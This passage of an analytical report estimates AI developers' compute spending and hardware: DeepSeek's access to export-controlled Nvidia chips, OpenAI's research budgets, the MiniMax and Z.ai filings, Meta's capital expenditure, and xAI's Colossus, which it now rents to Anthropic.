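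In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* also reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, the family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. According to Bloomberg's summary of the story, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. The sources were anonymous, and accounts of the number differ. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, cites the same outlet for about 2,000.

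Developers can also rent chips abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used Blackwell chips in Thailand. Renting them outside China doesn't appear to be illegal in itself, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Chips rented this way would not appear in company accounts as hardware purchases or in trade statistics as shipments to China.

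Poor disclosure also occurs outside China. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform and found that more than 40% had no public indication of which chips they were trained on.

### Capability from other companies' spending

Even a perfect count of DeepSeek's chips would not measure anything the company gained from work that others paid for. The most disputed way to benefit from such work is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

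The training itself is very cheap. In the last stages of making R1, DeepSeek trained V3's base model twice on 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by an earlier version of R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples came to about 6.4 billion tokens. By the same rule of six operations, this training took less than 0.1% of V3's pre-training compute, or about $5,000 at the same efficiency and rent. DeepSeek generated the data itself, but training on a competitor's answers would cost no more. Buying 6.4 billion tokens from o1 at its list price of $60 per million would have cost less than $400,000. Epoch AI suggests that this is why OpenAI might want to keep its models' full reasoning secret.

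It is less clear how much DeepSeek has taken from American models. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some of its training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but they didn't show how they knew. In early 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers. About two weeks later Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of unfairly harvesting data from its models to train their own. Both accusations are recounted by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a trade group with an interest in restricting Chinese competitors.

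The claims are credible because distillation is cheap and hard to prevent, although both accusers compete with DeepSeek and only they can see the traffic on their own systems. But the claims don't show how much distillation improved DeepSeek's models. It can't fully explain V3's efficiency, because DeepSeek still had to pre-train a strong base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning also works much better on a strong base model.

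Developers also gain capability from research that others publish. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimisation algorithm that other researchers had published, and it credits OpenAI for a technique that kept the training stable. Patel and colleagues expected Western companies, in turn, to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. A developer's own spending is therefore a poor measure of the research behind its models.

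### V4: compute without a bill

DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes in April 2026, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports enough to estimate the pre-training compute of each. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three quarters as much as V3. Even so, V4-Flash's base model beats that of V3.2, an updated V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks.

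The two models are also a small test of the MIT study's equation, since they come from the same developer and period. V4-Flash's base model scored 68.3% on MMLU-Pro. V4-Pro used 3.9 times the compute, for which the equation's overall slope predicts a score of about 77% and the slope for larger models predicts about 74%. It scored 73.5%. A single pair isn't conclusive, but it suggests that extra compute now raises scores on this test less than the overall slope implies.

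The introduction to V3's technical report included a table of costs. V4's report has no such table, and its description of the pre-training set-up doesn't list chips or chip-hours. If DeepSeek had used the same chips as for V3, with the same efficiency and hourly rent, pre-training V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million. The cost of post-training is harder to estimate because it includes training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, which DeepSeek then distilled into a single model.

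The best evidence about V4's hardware comes from the model files, which former OpenAI researcher Will DePue analyzed in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A model's parameters start out as random-looking numbers, which software generates from a single value called a seed. The software divides the work among the chip's processing units, so where each number ends up depends on how many units the chip has. Training leaves a few starting values unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occur in the data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduce these unchanged values.

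DePue found that V4-Flash matched Blackwell. An actual B300, which is a Blackwell chip, reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of numbers he tested, bit for bit. An older H100 reproduced none of them, but it reproduced the surviving values in V3, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it had used H800s. V4-Pro also matches Blackwell. An unusual configuration of AMD chips could leave the same pattern, but DePue thinks that very unlikely.

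This seems to be strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on them, because a developer can create the starting values on one machine and train on another. The method also can't reveal where the chips were or who owned them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the result, but by mid-November nobody had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

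DePue's estimates of how many chips DeepSeek used are much less certain. Kasanmascheff reports his estimate for V4-Flash as 1,000 to 1,500, with a possible range of 250 to 4,500. The size of a model and its training data determine roughly how many chip-hours it needs, but a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips. DePue assumed a run of six to eight weeks. For V4-Pro he estimated 3,000 chips in a cluster worth $200 million to $300 million, according to the Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The cluster figure is more than ten times the $16 million estimate for the run because it is the price of the hardware.

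Many headlines connected V4 with Ascend, the Chinese company Huawei's line of AI chips. DeepSeek's paper describes testing, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, one technique for moving data between experts. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concludes that the model probably still relied on Nvidia. In June, a team reported post-training V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend chips, but Huawei led that project, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

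DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, and ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. Lack of compute appears to be one reason. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk translates, reports that DeepSeek put off training a model that can also generate images because it was short of chips and cash.

OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that DeepSeek later raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026 and about 100 billion in October, together roughly $22 billion. The largest part will go towards a gigawatt-scale data centre, but adding capacity takes time. In November, DeepSeek limited how much free users could do because it didn't have enough chips and data centres.

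The cost of DeepSeek's next model may be even harder to estimate. According to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026), DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Estimates based on Nvidia's sales, prices and chip speeds would then miss most of the training run.

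## OpenAI's 2024 compute budget and the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

DeepSeek published the cost of one training run but little about the rest of its spending. For OpenAI in 2024, journalists saw figures for the whole year's compute, but outsiders have to estimate the cost of individual runs. Epoch AI combined the reported figures with such estimates and concluded that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, $5 billion of it on research and about $2 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million.

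### Where the $7 billion comes from

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. According to press reports, the documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that OpenAI charged only part of the research cost to 2024 and the rest to later years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $6.8 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added the two.

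These are cloud bills, because OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot.

To estimate spending on final training runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. This window is a quarter later than the spending period because a company pays for a training run some months before releasing the model.

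GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimate. Epoch AI worked out its cost from the chips and the calendar, using satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, among other evidence. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days that probably started in May 2024, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A middle value for each gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

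The run would have cost $130 million if all three values were at the low end, and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end. The ranges for other models are wider. Training Sora Turbo, which generates video, could have taken anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. But most of these models were much cheaper to train than GPT-4.5, so the errors matter less.

Under the same assumptions, the middle values and 15% to 35% utilisation put GPT-4.5's training compute at roughly 1.0 to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 809-model study used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably far too high. Even the largest cluster and the longest run in Epoch AI's ranges would have produced only 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP with every chip working at its full 8-bit speed throughout.

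Whether a training run counts as final also depends on whether the company releases the model. If OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 a failure and kept it in-house, the run would have counted as research. The share of spending attributed to final runs would then have dropped from about 10% to about 2%, even though OpenAI had spent the same amount.

### How firm the $5 billion is

The share of research compute that went to final runs depends quite a lot on the guess that OpenAI spread its research bill over two years. If the $1 billion was the whole bill, research compute came to $4 billion and final runs took 12% of it. If the $1 billion was one year's portion of a bill spread over four years, the total was $7 billion and final runs took 7%.

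A later Epoch AI article, *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), seems to use a lower total. It puts OpenAI's 2025 research compute at $8.3 billion and describes 2.3-fold growth as comparable to the increase from 2024. That implies about $3.6 billion for 2024, which is closer to the undoubled figure.

Accounts that leaked in June 2026 provide a check. The journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited statements in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and said that the Financial Times had independently verified them. The accounts show research and development costs of $7.81 billion in 2024, including researchers' pay. If research compute cost $5 billion, $2.8 billion would be left for staff, data and everything else, which is plausible. If it cost $7 billion, only $0.8 billion would be left, which looks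 too little. The accounts don't quite rule out the $7 billion figure, though, because they would show only 2024's part of any bill that OpenAI spread over several years.

The $1.8 billion figure for inference is less certain than it looks, because two related figures are well above it. OpenAI's audited cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving customers, was $2.65 billion, and Sevilla and colleagues cite a press report of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting.

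One early report suggested the opposite, that OpenAI spent more on inference than on research. In July 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, an anonymous source said that OpenAI was renting servers equivalent to 350,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and that about 290,000 of them were running ChatGPT. The accompanying estimate of inference costs was $4 billion. The source may have been describing a single cluster while OpenAI was training GPT-4.5 on another. The investor documents and the audited accounts are better evidence for the year as a whole, and both show that research cost much more than inference.

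The finding that final runs were a minority of research compute still holds. Even at a total of $3.6 billion, the final runs would have to cost $1.8 billion to make up half, and the highest estimate for the GPT-4.5 run is $1.2 billion.

None of these figures shows whether OpenAI kept its pledge of compute for alignment research.

### The same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI's 2024 spending could easily be an exception. In March 2026, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies had sold shares to the public in Hong Kong that January, and the sale documents disclosed how much they had spent on research compute. They had also published most of their models, which allowed Denain and Wu to estimate the cost of the final runs.

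| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI's budget was 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's, but all three companies spent less than a quarter of their budgets on final training runs. The totals for the two Chinese companies are much more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from share-sale documents. However, Z.ai's total covers only computing that it bought from others and leaves out the cost of equipment it owned. A separate Epoch AI table lists $142 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, which is more than the $141 million total for the full year, so either one of the figures is wrong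 or they count different things.

The cost of the final runs is an estimate in all three cases, and MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research budget in the calculation still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them.

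The shares are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers stop to find bugs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilisation and its other research 15%, final runs would have accounted for 10% of the money but about 18% of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to put a higher share of their budgets into the training run itself. A leading developer has to run many failed experiments before it learns which ideas work at scale. A follower can skip some of them by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves or training on its outputs. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps. If this is right, comparing total research budgets understates what a follower can achieve relative to the leader.

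MiniMax fits the prediction. Anthropic has also accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. These data aren't enough to tell whether followers need fewer experiments, because they cover three companies, the error margins are wide, and the result for MiniMax depends on a video model.

### How GPT-5 did better with less

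OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than a year after the GPT-4.5 training run probably ended. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT model had used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern and used less than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

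Ho's comparison with Grok 4 implies about 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-5, and the chip-hours above imply 1.0 to 2.3 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 may have used half as much compute as GPT-4.5 or nearly the same amount. Either way, the improvement didn't come from a much larger training run.

GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 came mainly from post-training. Until 2024, most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models such as o1 then let developers use much more compute in post-training, with large gains in performance. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten and still reach the same performance. In its illustrative example, which uses round numbers, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with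 $20 million and $2 million, a saving of about 90%. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run cost slightly less than Grok 4's, which was around $500 million, and the saving varies by benchmark.

This explains how OpenAI could use less compute but not why it chose to, since it could have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had too little time and too few chips for experiments. In reinforcement learning a model must attempt many tasks, and each attempt takes longer and costs more with a larger model. Good practice tasks are also slow to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this reasoning, but it fits the timing.

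Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. It thought that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller, but GPT-5 was the better model, so ranking the two by the size of their final runs would give the wrong order. Ranking them by research budget would give the right order, but this is weak evidence that budgets track capability, because the budget rises with nearly every new model.

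A yearly budget also cannot be converted into the cost of one model. Sevilla and colleagues tried this for GPT-5 and found no clean way, because earlier reasoning models such as o1 and o3 contributed to it and some of the work will also benefit its successors. As an illustration, they counted all of OpenAI's research and development spending, including staff, between the release of o3 in April 2025 and that of GPT-5 in August, which came to about $5 billion. A final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions. Estimates of GPT-5's cost can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more depending on which expenses they include.

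### The forecast for the next generation

In the same September 2025 article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. That is easy while post-training is 1% of the total, but at that rate it would match pre-training in eight months. After that, any further increase would enlarge the whole run almost in proportion. Epoch AI thought developers could keep up this pace for little more than a year and would then have to return to larger runs. It also said they might instead run short of good text or of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

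GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and there seems to be no public figure for its training compute. In July, Grok 4 was still the largest run on Epoch AI's list, so no earlier OpenAI model was known to have exceeded it. Astra's index score of 166, 16 points above GPT-5, doesn't establish that its training run was larger, since GPT-5 had improved on its predecessor without a larger run.

OpenAI had enough computing power for a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips were equivalent to 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the upper estimate for GPT-4.5, would have been about a quarter of that total at the end of 2024 and 6% a year later. This makes a larger run for Astra likely, but it doesn't show that OpenAI carried one out.

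### Spending in 2025 and 2026

We can also check Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 against the leaked accounts. Sevilla and colleagues based those estimates on press reports and revised them in March 2026, before the leak.

| 2025 | Estimate by Sevilla and colleagues | Closest figure in the audited accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $8.3 billion | $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft for research and development |
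| Inference | $8.8 billion | $7.5 billion cost of revenue, of which $6.05 billion went to Microsoft |
| All research and development | $15 billion | $19.18 billion |

The estimated compute total, $17.1 billion, is almost the same as the $17.2 billion that OpenAI's accounts show for all services from Microsoft. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because OpenAI also rented from other cloud companies and some of its payments to Microsoft may not have been for computing. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* describes a deal that gives Microsoft 20% of OpenAI's revenue, worth $866 million in the first three quarters of 2025 according to unconfirmed documents.

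Epoch AI's estimate and the accounts agree less well on the split between research and inference. Epoch AI puts it at roughly even, whereas the accounts show much more going to research. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI counted the cost of free users as marketing, which Sevilla and colleagues suspect it did for at least part of the year. But only $527 million of the Microsoft charges appear under sales and marketing, so this can't explain much of the difference. OpenAI probably spent more than $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025.

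OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, far more than the roughly $22 billion forecast in investor documents from that summer, as reported by Fortune (2025). The documents' revenue forecast of $13 billion was almost exactly right. OpenAI may have overspent by less than the cost figures suggest, because the documents may have left out non-cash items such as employee shares and credits for Microsoft computing. A person familiar with the accounts put the loss without those items at $8 billion, close to the $9 billion loss forecast in the documents, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026).

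The audited operating loss was $20.9 billion, which implies about $13 billion of non-cash costs. Sevilla and colleagues cite $6 billion of share awards to staff. If that figure is right, up to $7 billion remains for computing credits and other items, and OpenAI's cash spending could leave out a substantial part of the compute it used. The 2024 investor documents may also have left out compute that OpenAI didn't pay for in cash.

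Only reports and projections are available for 2026. Epoch AI says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. The investment research firm Sacra projects that inference will cost $14.1 billion. Subtracting that from Epoch AI's figure would leave about $36 billion, or 72%, for research, a much higher share than in 2025. The 72% is very rough because the two figures may come from different dates and define inference differently.

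Quarterly results suggest that the spending is under way. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* summarises investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, which show revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These figures imply adjusted costs of about $21 billion for the quarter, though that total is unaudited and includes staff and marketing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI projects $121 billion of compute spending by 2028. The projected and audited totals for 2025 were far apart, so a projection two years out is better evidence of OpenAI's plans than of the chips it will have.

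A public share sale would replace many of these estimates with audited figures, as it did for MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI has filed for one confidentially, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it won't happen in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

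## Meta and xAI: large hardware purchases and the models that followed

OpenAI has built its models almost entirely on rented chips. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought their own on a scale that few other developers could afford. Neither had held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by September 2026, which suggests that buying a lot of hardware isn't enough to produce the best models. Meta has since come close to the leaders. xAI's owner now rents much of its hardware to Anthropic, a competitor with better models.

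### What Meta's capital expenditure covers

Meta's capital expenditure rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. For 2026, Meta (2026) expects $135 billion to $145 billion, about three and a half times the 2024 total. In the third quarter it spent $34.9 billion, 54% of that quarter's revenue and $2.1 billion more than the cash its operations generated.

Much of this money has little to do with training large models. Meta's annual accounts list land, buildings, network equipment and unfinished construction alongside servers. The servers also run the AI systems that choose what the 3.64 billion daily users of Meta's apps see, including the advertisements that bring in nearly all of the company's revenue. ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) quotes Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, as saying that AI investments already bring in substantial extra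 advertising revenue, partly through better recommendations. She described the investments in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division behind Meta's newest models, as a source of future revenue. Meta doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the lab and its recommendation and advertising systems.

Capital expenditure also excludes most cloud rent, which counts as an operating expense. In October 2025 Li said that Meta would meet its growing needs partly through outside cloud providers, according to insider.gr's *Meta* (2025).

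Separate companies can also pay for a developer's data centres. That same month, Meta put Hyperion, a huge campus under construction in Louisiana, into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture is spending about $27 billion on buildings, power and cooling, and rents the campus to Meta on leases that initially run for four years. Meta buys the servers itself, so its capital expenditure should include the chips at Hyperion but not most of the campus around them. Meta has also guaranteed the investors part of the campus's value in case it leaves, so it carries much of the risk that an owner would.

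Meta's capital expenditure therefore overstates its spending on large models because of the advertising systems, and understates it because of the rented and jointly owned capacity. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The figure is good evidence that Meta has the means to train very large models, but it is no evidence of safety effort.

### Estimating Colossus from outside

Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its first large data centre, Colossus, started running in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, about four months after work on it began. By May 2026, Colossus and its successor, Colossus 2, together had more than a gigawatt of computing capacity at sites in Tennessee and Mississippi, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* (2026).

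xAI was a private company and published no accounts, so outsiders had to estimate its hardware by looking at its sites. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or next to the building. Epoch AI measures this cooling equipment in satellite images, estimates how much heat it can remove, and infers how much power the site can use. It compares the result with permits and company statements. Dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips, and multiplying that by the speed of a chip gives the site's computing power.

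The errors add up over these steps. Fans that look alike from above can remove different amounts of heat, and a building may have its cooling installed months before its chips. Even with satellite images, Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of chips in the GPT-4.5 cluster was two and a half times its lowest.

The type of chip matters as well. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that Colossus 1, as the first site is now called, has more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest goes to other server parts, networking and cooling. The newer GB200 systems in Colossus 2 need roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, but each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. Someone who saw 300 megawatts of cooling at a site full of H100s and mistook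 them for GB200s would estimate too few chips, 150,000, but overestimate the computing power by about 70%.

Permits aren't reliable either. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines at Colossus in aerial photographs, but the permit the county issued that July covered 15.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million chip-hours to train, which is still the best public figure for what xAI did with the hardware. All 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 could have done that in about 47 days. There seem to be no comparable estimates for Grok 4's successors, which may have used more compute. But in November 2026 Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends with Epoch AI's data, still listed a publicly announced training run above 10²⁷ FLOP as something to watch for.

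### Neither company on the list of record holders

In an analysis of data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI lists 23 record-setting models since GPT-4. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google five and Anthropic four. Meta and xAI made none. Epoch AI keeps separate records for models with and without reasoning, and five of the 23 set records only among models without it. The other 18 set overall records.

A list of record holders leaves out models that came close, so the table compares some of Meta's and xAI's models with the highest score at the time of release. The last column shows how long before each model's release a record holder first scored at least as high.

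| Model | Release | Score | Record at the time | Gap in points | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 11.6 | 7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 152.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | August 2026 | 155.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 7.3 | 6 |
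| Grok-2 (xAI) | December 2024 | 130.8 | o1-mini, 136.6 | 5.9 | 3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | April 2025 | 139.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 146.9 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | February 2026 | 152.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 4.1 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 Beta (xAI) | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 2026 | 153.9 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 8.6 | 7 |
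| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | August 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 6.3 | 6 |

According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete in METR's tests. If that still holds, a six-point gap means the leading model can handle tasks more than twice as long.

Grok 4 came very close to o3-pro on the index. Its 90% interval runs from 145.3 to 148.5 and overlaps most of the lower half of o3-pro's, so the scores don't establish which model was better. xAI needed the largest known training run to roughly match o3-pro, and a month later GPT-5 moved ahead with far less compute.

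xAI fell further behind after that, even with more hardware. Grok 4.3 Beta scored below Grok 4.20, which was two months older. Grok 4.5 did better, but the improvement may not be due to hardware. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was the first Grok the company trained with Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools.

Llama 4 disappointed people for reasons beyond its scores. Meta advertised a high rank on a website where users vote on the answers of anonymous models, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked much lower. Meta also announced a far larger model, Behemoth, and then postponed it. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 4 Maverick scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which had come out more than three months earlier. Meta's capital expenditure in 2024 was 7,000 times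 what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. That comparison is unfair for all the reasons that apply to DeepSeek's number, but it is still a reason not to infer a model's quality from its developer's capital expenditure.

Some of Llama 4's gap came from how it was trained. By April 2025 reasoning models held the record, and Llama 4 Maverick wasn't one. It trailed GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning, by 4.6 points. Meta had enough chips for large-scale reinforcement learning, so a hardware shortage can't easily explain why it was late with a reasoning model.

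### Muse and the changes since September

Meta rebuilt its AI work after Llama 4. It paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI division, and offered individual researchers very large pay packages. Very little of this spending counts as capital expenditure.

The first result, Muse Spark, was competitive but not outstanding. It scored 1427 on a test of work tasks run in April by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. That was ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1320 but well behind GPT-5.4 at 1676. Meta then released updates quickly, and by August it was tied with xAI for third place among American developers on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to the company's *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). In September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the generally available version of Muse Spark 1.3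 a score of 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 and behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, at 66.

Artificial Analysis revises its index often, so these scores are comparable only within one edition. Muse Spark 1.2, for instance, scored 54 in the August announcement and 57 in the September one.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, trained at its gigawatt-scale Prometheus data centre. By then the index had changed again. Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. It led on a test of legal work with 13.1 to Astra's 8.6, but trailed both Opus 5.5 and Astra on a medical test. Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*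 adds that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied with it for second on the general index.

This was a big change for Meta. According to Digital Trends' *Meta goes toe-to-toe with the big boys*, few people had considered the company a true contender a few months earlier. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". If he is right, Meta had no frontier model until after it had spent $111 billion on capital projects in 2024 and 2025, and a good part of its 2026 budget.

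GPT-6 Astra took Epoch AI's record in September, and by mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 held it with 174, according to Globaia. Neither Meta nor xAI holds it now, but Muse Wonder may have held it for a few weeks in between. Globaia counts 12 occasions on which the record passed from one developer to another. Epoch AI's September list, together with Astra and Fable 5.2, accounts for 11. The twelfth could be Muse Wonder's, but it could just as well come from Epoch AI recalculating old scores when it adds new models and tests. A small change would be enough, because Claude Opus 4.6 missed the record by less than 0.1 points in February 2026. Muse Wonder Full came second on the Artificial Analysis index, which is a reason to doubt that it held Epoch AI's record.

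### How xAI's hardware came to run Claude

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026 and later renamed the business SpaceXAI. Also in February, Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" on X, his social network. By early May he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and said he was impressed.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Two weeks later Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said that the company would also use GB200 chips in Colossus 2.

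SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while it moved in. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion. However, either company could end the contract with 90 days' written notice.

At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's total revenue was $4.7 billion and it lost $4.3 billion. Musk said the company didn't need all of its computing capacity, and SpaceX stated in its prospectus that it had enough left to train and run its own models.

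Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both came out after Anthropic had moved into Colossus 1, and each scored higher than any earlier Grok. Still, SpaceX probably wouldn't have rented so many chips to a competitor if it had believed that more chips would quickly give it the best model. Either it thought something else was holding Grok back, or it needed the income more than the chips. Both explanations weaken the case for using its hardware to predict how good its models will be.

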